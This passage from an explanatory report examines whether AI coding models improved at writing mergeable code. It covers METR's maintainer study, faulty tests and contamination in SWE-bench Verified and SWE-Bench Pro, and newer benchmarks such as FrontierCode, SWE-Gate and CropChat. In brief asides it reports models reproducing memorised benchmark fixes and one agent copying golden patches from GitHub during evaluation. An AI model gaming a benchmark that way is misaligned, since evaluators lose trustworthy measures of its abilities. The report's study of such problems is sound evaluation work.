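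To test this impression, the blogger used leave-one-out cross-validation. You remove one of the five models, fit a curve to the other four, and see how well the curve predicts the one you removed. You repeat this for each model and average the squared errors, so a lower score means better predictions.

| Shape fitted to the merge rates | Average squared error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Rising straight line | 0.0129 | 11.4 points |
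| One step up, then flat | 0.0117 | 10.8 points |
| Flat throughout | 0.0100 | 10.0 points |

The flat line won, and the blogger concluded that language models "have not improved in their programming abilities for over a year".

The post is right that the four models other than Claude 3.5 Sonnet show no obvious upward trend in merge rates. But those models were released within about seven months of each other, and the test is too weak to distinguish a flat trend from a moderate rise.

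The problem is clearest when the test leaves out Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Predicting that model's result then means extending the rising line back eight months from a cluster of four points, so a small error in the slope becomes a large error in the prediction. The flat line avoids this problem because its slope is fixed at zero. With these release dates, more than half of the rising line's expected error comes from this one prediction, even if progress was linear.

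On average, a sloped line scores better than a flat one only if the yearly rise is about twice the typical scatter of individual models around the trend. The sloped line's error score implies a scatter of about 7 points, so the merge rate would have to climb by about 14 points a year. The raw merge rate in METR's data climbed by about 12.5 points a year, so the flat line could be expected to score better even if that rise was entirely real.

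Only one model came out before the step, so when the test removes that model, no data are left to estimate the lower level. The post doesn't explain how the blogger dealt with this. They also chose where to put the step after looking at the chart, which gives it an unfair advantage over the straight line.

Taken literally, the winning flat line would also mean that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but METR reported a large increase in accepted patches between them. According to the post itself, there may have been a step up at that point.

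Another weakness is that the five models aren't successive versions of one product. Opus was Anthropic's larger and more expensive line, Sonnet was its mid-range line, and GPT-5 came from OpenAI. GPT-5 did worse with maintainers than expected for its release date, which pulls down the later part of the chart. The three Sonnet models are the fairest comparison, and their time horizons based on maintainers' decisions rose from 2 to 6 to 8 minutes. Three uncertain estimates can't establish a trend either, but they don't suggest that improvement had stopped.

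Acceptance on the first attempt also misses some kinds of progress, such as Claude Opus 4's shift from failed attempts to working patches that only needed tidying.

### The replies

Programmers who disputed the post pointed to its mix of models and the absence of any newer than Claude Sonnet 4.5. Many also argued from their own experience. Some had seen a dramatic improvement, while others thought only the harnesses had got better.

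In the Hacker News discussion that mustaphah had started about METR's study, one commenter objected to METR's straight line because it would eventually predict merge rates above 100%, and recommended a logistic curve instead. kqr, who appears to be the blogger, answered that the two are practically the same over such a narrow range of values and had done equally well in cross-validation. That convincingly defends the straight line, but the small number of models is a much bigger problem.

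The blogger acknowledged part of this. In a postscript, the blogger mentions claims that models had improved again since September 2025, but responds that nobody had measured the newer models' merge rates as carefully. The blogger argued that people had made similar claims throughout 2025 and that METR's data hadn't supported them. In Entropic Thoughts' *LLMs are not getting better, SQL in Haskell, and maths!* (2026), a newsletter promoting the post, the blogger admits to being a pessimist about data who will call a slight upward trend no trend. That habit is reasonable for someone who wants to avoid false alarms, but failing to detect improvement isn't evidence that there was none, and "over a year" includes almost six months for which METR had no models.

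### What is known about newer models

Many programmers date the biggest change to the weeks just after METR's cutoff. *November Inflection* (2026), an article on the software developer Martin Fowler's website, describes November 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, as an important point for AI-assisted programming. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted on Simon Willison's Weblog (2026), said that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since".

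METR found similar evidence in a follow-up to the productivity trial, concluding that newer tools probably speed developers up. According to METR's *february 2026 progress report* (2026), some developers refused to take part or kept certain work out of the follow-up, so METR considers the method unreliable and thinks the true benefit was probably larger than the raw data showed. But a tool can save time without producing patches that are ready to merge, so this doesn't settle the question about merge rates.

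*Do Newer Models Produce Better Patches?* (Sun, Ståhl and colleagues, July 2026) compared the code written by an older and a newer model from each of two families: Claude Sonnet 4 with Claude Opus 4.6, and DeepSeek R1 with DeepSeek V3.2. All four models attempted SWE-bench Lite, a 300-problem subset of the original benchmark, in the same harness.

Opus 4.6 resolved 133 issues, up from 108 for Sonnet 4, and the newer DeepSeek model resolved 133, up from 79 for the older one. To compare quality fairly, Sun and colleagues used only the issues that both models in a family had resolved, which left 71 for Claude and 56 for DeepSeek. They then checked the code with two programs. CodeQL searches for patterns linked to security, reliability and maintenance problems, and CodeScene scores how easy the code's structure is to maintain.

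The newer models showed no consistent improvement. CodeQL gave the two Claude models the same result on 66 of the 71 issues, and the two DeepSeek models the same result on 52 of the 56. CodeScene found differences on 10 of the Claude issues, and more of these favoured the newer model, but not significantly. Opus 4.6 wrote smaller patches than Sonnet 4, with a median of 3 changed lines instead of 6, but DeepSeek's median rose from 4 lines to 6.5.

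These results don't show that quality stood still. Sun and colleagues point out that the CodeQL comparison found so few differences that it could not have reached statistical significance even if all of them had favoured the newer model. The comparison was also restricted to issues that the older model could resolve, which are probably easier and so leave less room for improvement. The Claude comparison mixes a mid-range model with a top one, and a spending limit of $0.50 per issue may have affected some models more than others.

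The tools are also a poor substitute for a maintainer. CodeQL reported more problems after the change than before it for 50.5% of the golden patches, which human maintainers had merged, compared with 5% to 15% of the AI-written ones. Neither program is meant to judge whether a patch fits the project's design.

Later work by METR has focused on other questions. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's main time horizon series with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models were still weaker at tasks requiring judgment than at coding. For example, METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Designing evaluations is very different from fixing bugs, but here too people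 were harder to satisfy than automatic checks.

METR's list of notes up to mid-November 2026 contains no second round of maintainer reviews, and no other group appears to have repeated the study with newer models. The closest substitute is FrontierCode, which Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) built around maintainers' own criteria. *Introducing FrontierCode* reports that Claude Opus 4.8 scored 13.4% on the hardest tasks. FrontierCode's tasks and scoring are too different to extend METR's trend line, so Claude Sonnet 4.5 is still the newest model on that line.

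## Faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro, February to October 2026

About 44% of the agents' attempts failed the tests, and METR calculated its 24-point gap by assuming that maintainers would have rejected all of them. That assumption is safe only if the tests rarely fail good code. In 2026, OpenAI and others found that the tests fail good code more often than the 2024 screening of SWE-bench Verified had suggested.

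### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

On 23 February 2026, about two weeks before METR published its study, OpenAI reported that it had re-examined the 138 problems in the benchmark that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each problem independently, and another team checked any fault they found.

They concluded that at least 59.4% of the 138 problems had faults that made them extremely difficult or impossible, even for a very capable model or person. In 35.5% of the problems, the tests were too narrow and accepted only one way of writing the fix. In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked behaviour that the issue never mentioned. Another 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

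One of the narrow tests comes from pylint, a tool that checks Python code and can draw diagrams of a program's structure. The issue was a request to add type hints, the notes in Python code that say what kind of value a variable holds, to the diagrams. The human contributor wrote a helper function called `get_annotation`, and the tests import it by that name. The name isn't in the issue, so an agent can get the diagrams right and still fail because the test file crashes before it checks anything. This test remained in the benchmark even though SWE-bench's creators had tried to remove problems like this in 2023 and OpenAI's developers had screened for unfair tests in 2024.

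One example of a wide test comes from SymPy. Its function `nthroot_mod` solves equations in which only the remainder after division matters, and an issue reported that it sometimes missed the answer 0. The human contributor fixed this and two other issues with the function in the same pull request. The tests cover all three issues, but the agent sees only one. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed that one correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

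The 59.4% applies to the 138 problems that o3 struggled with, where you would expect to find most of the unfair tests. It amounts to 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. OpenAI didn't review the other 362, but the tests for those problems can't be blocking many good patches if o3 passed them consistently.

The share of problems with faulty tests also differs from the share of good patches that those tests reject. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) draws this distinction when discussing SWE-ABS, a project that added stronger tests to SWE-bench Verified to catch more bad patches. Such tests can easily reject good patches too. On 53 of the 500 problems, the new tests depended on particular behaviour of the golden patch, and the researchers had to revise or remove them.

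### Signs that models had seen the answers

OpenAI's other complaint was contamination, the presence of a benchmark's problems or answers in a model's training data. OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a new Django setting called `edit_only`, which isn't specified in the issue. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the detail that Django had added a setting of that name around version 4.1.

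This example is a little ambiguous, since many Django programmers also know what version 4.1 contains. OpenAI's next experiment gave clearer evidence. It had GPT-5 question three other models about each problem for up to 15 turns, varying its approach to draw out what they remembered. A judge model rated how much specific information each answer revealed, and another checked that GPT-5 hadn't given the answer away. OpenAI's staff then read the worst cases that it published.

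All three models had memorised at least some of the material. GPT-5.2 produced the exact fix for a Django login problem from a fragment of the issue. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted word for word a comment from an astronomy library's code. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a problem's ID, described the bug and reproduced the fix, including its line numbers.

OpenAI didn't report how many of the 500 problems each model could recall, so these examples show that contamination exists but not how much it raises scores. OpenAI still concluded that further gains on SWE-bench Verified would increasingly reflect exposure to the benchmark in training. It stopped reporting the score and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

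### SWE-Bench Pro and the July audit

SWE-Bench Pro, developed by the data company Scale AI, has longer tasks in several programming languages. Each task comes with a problem description and a list of requirements. According to Scale Labs, the benchmark contains 1,865 tasks, of which 731 are public. The public tasks come from projects whose licences require anyone who distributes a modified version to share the code on the same terms. Scale hoped this would deter AI companies from training on them. OpenAI's probes found less contamination than in SWE-bench Verified, and no model could reproduce a whole golden patch word for word.

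The best score on SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI audited this benchmark too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* dates to 8 July 2026, describes the audit. An automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents then investigated each one by running tests and reading the project's code, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the total. Five software engineers separately reviewed each flagged task, and their reviews put the number at 249, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

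Some faults were tiny. One task asked for code that turns a table of contents into text, and the instructions showed each line starting with one space. The hidden tests required two, so an agent that followed the instructions failed. Other tasks had the opposite fault and tested so little that an incomplete solution could pass. The engineers chose this as the most common problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents did so for 4.1%.

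The engineers looked only at tasks the filter had flagged, so the audit couldn't catch faults in the other 445. OpenAI withdrew its advice to use SWE-Bench Pro and didn't name a replacement. The software engineer Jatin Ganhotra complains in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (*Communications of the ACM*, 2026) that OpenAI never published its verdicts on individual tasks for either benchmark. Outsiders therefore can't remove the faulty SWE-bench Verified problems from METR's sample and recalculate the gap.

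The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the analytics firm Artificial Analysis had dropped SWE-Bench Pro in mid-June because some models copied the solution from a project's history. A model can do this even if it didn't see the solution in training, as long as the harness gives it access to that history.

### The repaired version, SWE-Bench Pro V2

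In October 2026, researchers at Scale AI and Reflection AI released a repaired set of 642 public tasks. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes how they repaired 391 tasks and removed 89. The table counts each task under its main fault.

| Main fault | Repaired | Removed |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require something the instructions never mention | 119 | 22 |
| Instructions contradict the tests | 10 | 5 |
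| Instructions give away part of the solution or the tests | 18 | 4 |
| Tests miss part of the change or check incidental details | 1 | 33 |
| Faults in the grading software or its setup | 228 | 19 |
| Other | 15 | 6 |

Together, these make up 66% of the original tasks, but that doesn't mean two thirds were unfair. For 223 of the repaired tasks, the only specific change was to grading files, for example to run only the relevant tests instead of the project's entire test suite.

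When the tests checked for something missing from the instructions, Dan and colleagues added it to the instructions rather than changing the tests. A second engineer, who had not seen the original task or the golden patch, then had to pass the hidden tests with a solution written from the new instructions. One task involved listing the applications on a Mac. The tests expected the name "Sample", but agents reasonably returned "Sample.app". No earlier run had succeeded, but all five systems in the comparison did once Dan and colleagues added an instruction to drop the ".app" ending.

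They also cut off agents' internet access, after one leading model had copied golden patches from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, the model solved only 237 of those tasks.

On the repaired tasks, scores range from 87.2% for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 99.4% for Claude Opus 5, which failed only four tasks. Dan and colleagues acknowledge that models may still have memorised solutions in training. The near-perfect scores are also weak evidence of whether maintainers would merge the patches, because the benchmark still grades them only with tests. The repairs make the tasks less like ordinary issues in one way, since the instructions now include details that a contributor might otherwise learn only from a reviewer.

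### How many failing patches maintainers might have accepted

METR justified its assumption partly by OpenAI's 2024 screening, which is less reassuring after the 2026 audit. The assumption's other support is the small check in which maintainers found an acceptable failing patch for one of 27 issues. That result is compatible with maintainers accepting up to 19% of failing patches, which would roughly halve the adjusted gap. The gap would disappear only if they accepted about 37%, the same rate as for passing patches, and the tests would then be useless as a guide to what maintainers want.

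Aggarwal and Hu's November 2026 study, *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, helps to narrow this range. They had two AI models read the issue and tests for every SWE-bench Verified problem and judge whether the tests would reject some reasonable fix. They classed a problem's tests as too strict only if both models did. On problems with known answers, this method caught 89% of those with overly strict tests and wrongly flagged 4% of those with fair tests.

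It flagged 117 of the 500 problems, including 22 of the 95 in METR's sample. In one, the task was to make pylint follow a standard for where programs store their data, using a folder named in the issue, but the tests require a different folder. None of the 30 best leaderboard entries passed those tests.

Aggarwal and Hu then had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen the tests that required more than the issue did, and regraded 2,186 patches that had failed only tests of the fix itself. Of these, 61% passed, which would raise the score of each of the top 30 entries by 33 to 60 problems. The median gain was 45 problems, or 9% of the benchmark.

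Some of those patches are probably wrong, because looser tests also let bad code through. When the researchers made the model loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed patches passed. Many of those they inspected still missed a related case. They therefore treat their figures as an upper bound on how many good patches the tests reject.

If 9% of METR's attempts were like this, about 43 of the failing patches would have passed fairer tests. Maintainers accepted 37% of the patches that did pass. At the same rate, they would have accepted about 16 of the 43, or 8% of all failing patches, and the adjusted gap would be about 19 points. If they had accepted the 43 as often as golden patches, the gap would still be about 15 points. Faulty tests probably had a smaller effect than this, since METR's models scored well below the top 30 entries and more of their failures were presumably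 real.

Fairer tests would also raise the grader's scores, so they wouldn't close the gap between the two measures. In this example, the pass rate would rise by 9 points and the adjusted merge rate by only 5, leaving them about 28 points apart.

None of this changes the finding that maintainers would reject roughly half of passing patches. Strict tests may even have raised the share of passing patches that maintainers would accept, because a patch that happens to match the golden patch's names and wording is more likely to pass a narrow test and may also be more likely to please a maintainer.

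### How contamination could affect merge rates

Wu, He and colleagues (2026), in *BenchChecker*, estimated how much contamination raises scores. They reasoned that a model had probably seen a fix if it had trained on the project's code and the fix was still in that code shortly before the model's training data ended. To test whether a model had trained on the code, they checked whether it could complete unusual snippets from the project. When they removed all the suspect problems, the scores of the top ten leaderboard entries fell by 5.2% to 11.8% of their original value.

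One of the ten uses Claude Opus 4, which is also in METR's study. It resolved 73.2% of all the problems, but only 66.7% of the 174 that Wu and colleagues considered clean. The clean problems include a larger share of long tasks, and adjusting for this raises the score to 69.6%, so harder problems explain nearly half of the drop. With only 174 problems, the rest could be chance. The drop for GPT-5 was similar. These results suggest that contamination modestly inflated the scores of 2025's models, though memorised fixes may also help with the problems classified as clean.

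The effect on METR's results depends on what the models had memorized. A model that reproduces an entire golden patch will pass the tests, and maintainers will probably accept its patch about as often as they accept the original. Suppose a tenth of the passing patches were such copies and maintainers accepted 68% of them. Maintainers would then have accepted only 34% of the other passing patches, which is half the rate for golden patches, compared with 55% of that rate for all passing patches. On new issues, where no model could have seen the answer, maintainers would then reject a larger share of passing patches than METR found.

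A model that has memorized only a detail, such as the name `edit_only`, may pass a narrow test without writing better code. This raises the grader's score more than the merge rate, so METR would have found a smaller gap between the two on new issues.

METR doesn't report checking how closely the agents' patches matched the golden ones, so it's unclear which effect was larger. Such a comparison is fairly simple. *SWE Atlas* (2026), which presents a benchmark that includes restructuring code and writing tests, compared agents' successful solutions with the human ones and found too little similarity to suggest copying. It also reports that Anthropic screened SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro for signs of memorisation when it released Claude Opus 4.7, and left the suspect problems out of its headline scores.

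## Benchmarks built to score whether code would be merged, June to November 2026

Fairer tests still can't detect that a patch duplicates an existing function or ignores a project's conventions. METR found such faults by paying four maintainers to read patches, an expense that would recur with every new generation of models. Several groups have since tried a cheaper approach, in which they write down a reviewer's requirements once and software checks any number of patches against them.

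On 8 June 2026, Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, released FrontierCode, a benchmark that scores whether code would be merged. The announcement cites METR's experiments as one reason for building the benchmark.

### How FrontierCode grades a patch

More than 20 open-source developers wrote FrontierCode's 150 tasks for 36 projects they help maintain. Lu, Pan and colleagues report that each task took over 40 hours to create. The maintainers chose the tasks, some of which combine several pull requests or start from an informal request. The task descriptions are about a third as long as those in SWE-Bench Pro, but the agent also receives the project's rules for testing, linting and style.

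For each task, the maintainer wrote a rubric, a list of weighted criteria. Some criteria are blockers, meaning that the maintainer would refuse to merge a patch that failed them. The rest cover things like readability that a maintainer would prefer but might not insist on. The grading software checks the criteria in six ways:

| What it checks | How it checks |
|---|---|
| The program does what the task asked | Runs hidden tests on the patched code |
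| The code still builds and follows the style rules | Runs a command, such as the project's linter, and looks for errors |
| The agent's own tests are useful | Runs them on the unfixed code, where they should fail |
| The program works, on tasks with many valid solutions | Has a language model adapt the tests to the patch, then runs them |
| The patch changes only what it needs to | Compares the files and number of lines changed with set limits, sometimes with a language model checking where the changes fall |
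| The code is well written | Has a language model review the patch against the maintainer's written instructions |

The third check catches tests that would pass whether or not the bug was there. Suppose an agent fixes a function that crashes when it averages an empty list, and adds a test that the average of 1, 2 and 3 is 2. That test also passes on the broken code, so it would not count. The check is weaker for tasks that add a new function, because any test that calls the function will fail on the original code.

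Adapting the tests is meant to prevent false negatives like the pylint problem in SWE-bench Verified, where the tests import a helper function by a name that the issue never mentions. A language model can replace that name with the one the agent chose, but it may also adapt the tests to a mistake in the agent's code. After Aggarwal and Hu had a model loosen SWE-bench tests, some incomplete patches passed.

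The author of a rubric tests it for weaknesses by trying to get a passing score with a deliberately bad solution, then writing a good but unusual solution to see whether the rubric wrongly rejects it. The author also writes four solutions that should earn scores spread between 0% and 100%. A more experienced contributor and a Cognition researcher review the result.

### A patch that works and scores zero

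One of the published examples comes from jsonschema, a C++ project. The task is to create a `LOG_WARNING()` function and use it for every warning in the program. The function must prefix each message with "warning:" and send it to standard error, the output channel programs use to report problems, even if the user hasn't asked for detailed output.

For warnings that run over several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent the first line through `LOG_WARNING()` and the rest straight to `std::cerr`, C++'s standard error stream. The user sees the same text either way, but if a maintainer later changes `LOG_WARNING()` to write to a file, only the first line of each warning will go there and the rest will still appear on the screen. The maintainer made this a blocker, so the patch scores zero.

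A real reviewer could well ask for this change, and the agent could make it in a minute. METR's progress scores would have shown that such a patch was nearly ready, but FrontierCode gives no credit for being close.

The following table scores two patches for this task, with invented weights and some invented criteria.

| Criterion | Blocker? | Weight | Patch A | Patch B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings reach standard error with the prefix | Yes | 4 | Met | Met |
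| The project builds and its formatter changes nothing | Yes | 2 | Met | Met |
| Every line of a warning goes through `LOG_WARNING()` | Yes | 2 | Met | Not met |
| New tests cover the function | No | 1 | Not met | Met |
| The code is easy to read | No | 1 | Met | Met |

Patch A meets all three blockers and earns 9 of the 10 points, or 90%. Patch B would have earned 8 points, but it fails a blocker and gets 0%. If a model wrote patch A in three runs out of five and patch B in the other two, its score would be 54% and its pass rate 60%. The score can never be higher than the pass rate, because a passing patch earns at most 100%.

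### The first results

Cognition ran each model five times at every available level of reasoning effort and reported the level with the best average. This slightly favours models with more levels, since the best of several noisy averages is often partly due to chance.

Claude Opus 4.8 came first, with 13.4% on the hardest 50 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 51.8% on all 150. GPT-5.5 scored 6.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 4.7% on the hardest 50. The best open-weight model, Kimi K2.6, scored 3.8%, 16% and 37% on the three sets.

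Each set contains the one before it, so you can estimate how the models did on the easier tasks. If they average 34.3% on the 100 hardest tasks and 13.4% on the hardest 50, they must average about 55% on the other 50.

| Tasks | Claude Opus 4.8 | Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Hardest 50 | 13.4% | 3.8% |
| Middle 50 (calculated) | 55% | 28% |
| Easiest 50 (calculated) | 87% | 79% |

These calculations assume each model did best at the same effort level on every set. They make the benchmark look much easier than the 13.4% that Cognition put first. On the easiest third of the tasks, even the open-weight model produced patches that met the maintainers' blockers at least 79% of the time. Cognition doesn't explain how it ranked the tasks by difficulty. If it used the models' own results, the low scores on the hardest third partly result from how the tasks were selected.

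### Version 2.0

Cognition later revised the benchmark as version 1.1. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, a run in this version scores zero if the agent looked up the solution on the internet. On 27 October 2026, Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* introduced harder tasks, including security fixes and performance improvements, from 55% more projects. It has 43% more blockers than version 1.1, and its reference solutions change 89% more lines on average.

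| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | −9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | −10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | −19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | −21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | −22.7 |
| SWE-2 (Cognition's own model) | 50.0% | 23.9% | −26.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | −24.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | −26.5 |

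These launch scores don't cover models released since. The eight models were within 11 points of each other on version 1.1 but are spread over 28 points on version 2.0. A buyer who saw only the older scores might have thought the cheaper models had nearly caught up.

Part of the added difficulty comes from what Cognition calls thoroughness criteria. A task might describe a bug in one part of the program when the same bug also exists in a similar part nearby, and it is reasonable to expect a contributor to fix both. But OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified counted tests as faulty when they checked behaviour that the issue never mentioned, so some people could consider such a requirement unfair. Its fairness depends on whether a competent programmer could have worked it out from the instructions and the code, which in FrontierCode is decided by the people who write and review the tasks.

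### How much the scores can be trusted

Outsiders can't check those decisions because Cognition keeps the tasks private. It has a good reason to, since SWE-bench Verified's public problems had leaked into models' training data. But because that benchmark's tests were public, researchers could also study the unfair ones. Epoch AI lists FrontierCode results on its website, but it takes them from Cognition's leaderboard, so they aren't an independent check.

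Cognition claims that FrontierCode has an 81% lower error rate than other benchmarks. It applies the figure to false positives in one part of its announcement and to all grading errors in another, and doesn't say who decided which verdicts were errors. The most useful check would be to ask maintainers who hadn't written the rubrics whether they would merge the graded patches, without showing them the scores. Neither the June nor the October announcement reports doing this. There is good evidence that maintainers put a lot of thought into the criteria, but not that the final verdicts match what maintainers would decide.

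Cognition also has a commercial interest in the results. Its *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) advertises the company's coding model by citing its 50.0% score on version 1.1, which is within a point of Claude Fable 5.1's, and says the model is 64% cheaper. Almost seven weeks later, Cognition published results that ranked the same model sixth of eight on version 2.0. A company rigging the benchmark in its own favour would be unlikely to publish that ranking.

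Cognition made SWE-2 by training Kimi K3 further. SWE-2 beat Kimi K3 by 5.8 points on version 1.1 and by 6.2 on version 2.0, so the benefit of that training carried over to the new tasks. This suggests that SWE-2's large drop didn't come from Cognition tuning it to the older tasks. It doesn't rule out subtler advantages, such as training a model on the kinds of criteria Cognition knows its benchmark uses.

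In 80% of the version 2.0 tasks, the reference solution differs from the human patch that the project merged, up from 60% in the first version. Cognition says that its reviews often found subtle problems in the merged code, and that in one case an AI agent found a security hole, which the company reported to the project. Correcting these problems improves the reference solutions, but it also means that the benchmark's standard may be higher than the one the projects applied, and some of the merged human patches might fail a blocker. Cognition doesn't report how those patches would score.

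### Why these scores can't be compared with METR's

Claude Opus 5.5's 45.5% is an average score, not a merge rate, so it doesn't show that AI has doubled the roughly 21% of issues on which METR's maintainers accepted a patch. A model could get the same score by passing 46% of the time with almost perfect marks, or 60% of the time with about three quarters of the points.

FrontierCode's maintainers chose difficult tasks, while most of the fixes in SWE-bench Verified would take an engineer less than an hour. METR told its reviewers to ignore missing tests, but FrontierCode's rubrics can grade the tests an agent writes. FrontierCode also has no equivalent of METR's correction for how often maintainers rejected human patches.

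These differences make FrontierCode stricter, but a fixed rubric can also be more lenient than a person. A maintainer can object to anything in a patch, including mistakes the rubric doesn't cover.

The announcements don't give the share of patches that pass FrontierCode's behavioural tests but fail a blocker about something other than behaviour, which is the figure that would come closest to answering METR's question. For now, the scores are most useful for comparing models on the same version, though even then the models ran in different harnesses, including Claude Code, Codex and Devin.

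### Turning review comments into tests

SWE-Gate, the September 2026 benchmark that tests whether agents follow requirements from code reviews, doesn't need a language model to judge the patches. He and colleagues turned each requirement into an ordinary test, which is cheap to run and doesn't depend on a judge's opinion. They built the tasks as follows:

1. A language model reads the review comments on merged pull requests and picks out specific requests. Fixed rules then remove vague requests and ones about things like formatting.
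2. An AI agent looks for a place in another project where the same requirement would make sense. It plants a bug there and writes a functional test that detects it.
3. The agent writes a second test for the reviewer's requirement, plus two fixes for the bug, one that breaks the requirement and one that respects it.
4. The software runs the tests on each version of the code, and keeps the task only if the results match the table below.
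5. A language model screens the remaining tasks for unnatural ones, and the researchers read every task that is left.

| Version of the code | Functional test | Requirement test |
|---|---|---|
| Original code | Passes | – |
| With the planted bug | Fails | – |
| With a fix that breaks the requirement | Passes | Fails |
| With a fix that respects the requirement | Passes | Passes |

The last two rows show that a patch can fix the bug without meeting the reviewer's requirement, and that a patch can do both. In one task, a program silently accepts a data type it can't save. The functional test checks for the error requested in the issue. The reviewer also requires the error message to name the unsupported type, so the requirement test checks that the message contains "complex128".

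Four models whose instructions included the requirement wrote 644 patches that fixed the bug, but 221 of them (34%) broke the requirement. The best model, GPT-5.5, passed both tests on 52.8% of the tasks.

When the requirement was left out of the agents' instructions, about 49% of the working patches broke it. The similarity to METR's "roughly half" is a coincidence. The agents had no way of knowing some of these requirements, and He and colleagues kept only tasks where a natural fix could break the rule. Each task also has only one such requirement, whereas a maintainer may have dozens in mind. The benchmark is good for measuring whether agents follow a reviewer's instructions, but it can't be used to estimate how often a reviewer would reject their work.

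When the fix had to cover more than the reported case, the three stronger models met the requirement in only 46% to 63% of their working patches, compared with 74% to 82% when they had to keep a missing value distinct from an empty one. The first kind of requirement resembles FrontierCode's thoroughness criteria, so two very different benchmarks suggest that agents tend to fix only the reported case.

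The main weakness is that the reviewers' comments were about other projects. No maintainer of the project in the task asked for the requirement, and He and colleagues are the only people who checked that it belongs there. About half of the tasks involve how a program reports errors, so the set is also narrower than ordinary code review.

### Language models as judges of quality

Tests can't cover requirements like "keep this readable", so Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions*, had a language model judge them. For their November benchmark, CropChat, they reconstructed 242 tasks in 61 public projects from recordings of developers working with coding agents. They also built 56 tasks from one company's private code.

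An AI agent wrote the instructions, hidden tests and quality rubric for each task. A patch has to pass the tests and then a quality check, in which a language model reads it three times. Each time, the model gives 0, 1 or 2 points for clarity, for design and for fit with the rest of the project. A 0 means a fault serious enough to block a merge, and a 1 means acceptable. To pass, a patch needs a median total of at least 3 points, and no category can get a 0 more than once. An invented example shows how the two rules work together:

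| Reading | Clarity | Design | Fit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Second | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Third | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

The median total is 4, which is high enough, but design got a 0 twice, so the patch fails.

The best of the 12 combinations of model and harness, Kimi K3 in Codex, passed 39.3% of the time. Nearly all the failures were test failures. The quality check rejected only 2.1% of the patches that passed the tests.

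METR's maintainers asked for changes to about 62% of the passing AI patches and 32% of the human ones, while the check in the CropChat study found problems in only 2% of the AI code. The models in that study are newer and may well write better code, but a lenient check is a more likely reason for so low a rate. The researchers dropped any task whose reference solution failed the check, and those solutions came from developers working with AI agents. The instructions also include most of the requirements that still applied when the original work ended, so the agents probably have less to infer than in FrontierCode.

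Four engineers at the company reviewed a sample of the private tasks and approved at least 97% of the rubric criteria in each category, which is evidence that the judge's criteria were sensible. But the engineers didn't grade the agents' patches, so the study doesn't show whether they would have agreed with the judge's verdicts.

On the company's private code, the check rejected 13 of the 103 patches that passed the tests (12.6%). Ten of the 13 came from the OpenCode harness, all written by GPT-5.6 Terra. That model had passed the tests 36 times in OpenCode and 36 times in Codex, but the check rejected only one of its Codex patches. METR had guessed that a weak harness would affect test scores and maintainers' decisions about equally. These results are weak evidence against that, although the harness made almost no difference to the same model's quality scores on CropChat.

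The tests in CropChat are also imperfect. Lu, Zeng and colleagues checked 30 tasks whose tests had needed revision, treating GPT-6 Astra's judgment of each patch as the correct answer. On patches from two models, the revised tests still rejected 34% and 49% of the correct patches and accepted 24% and 30% of the wrong ones. Those 30 tasks were probably harder to test than the rest.

The cheapest approach uses no tests. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that reads the issue and the code before the fix, then writes a rubric for about $0.25 per task. Rubrics for all of SWE-bench Verified would cost about $125, excluding the cost of judging the patches. The researchers scored patches that had failed the benchmark's tests, from 15 systems. Ranking the systems by these scores gave almost the same order as ranking them by the number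 of issues they resolved.

That is a surprisingly good result for patches that the tests give no credit. But it only shows that the rubrics rank systems much as the tests do, and METR's maintainers often disagreed with the test results on individual patches. The rubrics may be more useful before the work starts. The agent can write a rubric without seeing a solution, so a maintainer could read and correct it before anyone writes any code.

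## What happens to AI pull requests in real projects, 2025 to 2026

In 2025, real projects accepted far more agent-written code than METR's maintainers did. Those projects had to decide whether to merge the code. Nobody merged any code as a result of METR's review, and the benchmarks that followed it only score patches.

### Merge rates on GitHub

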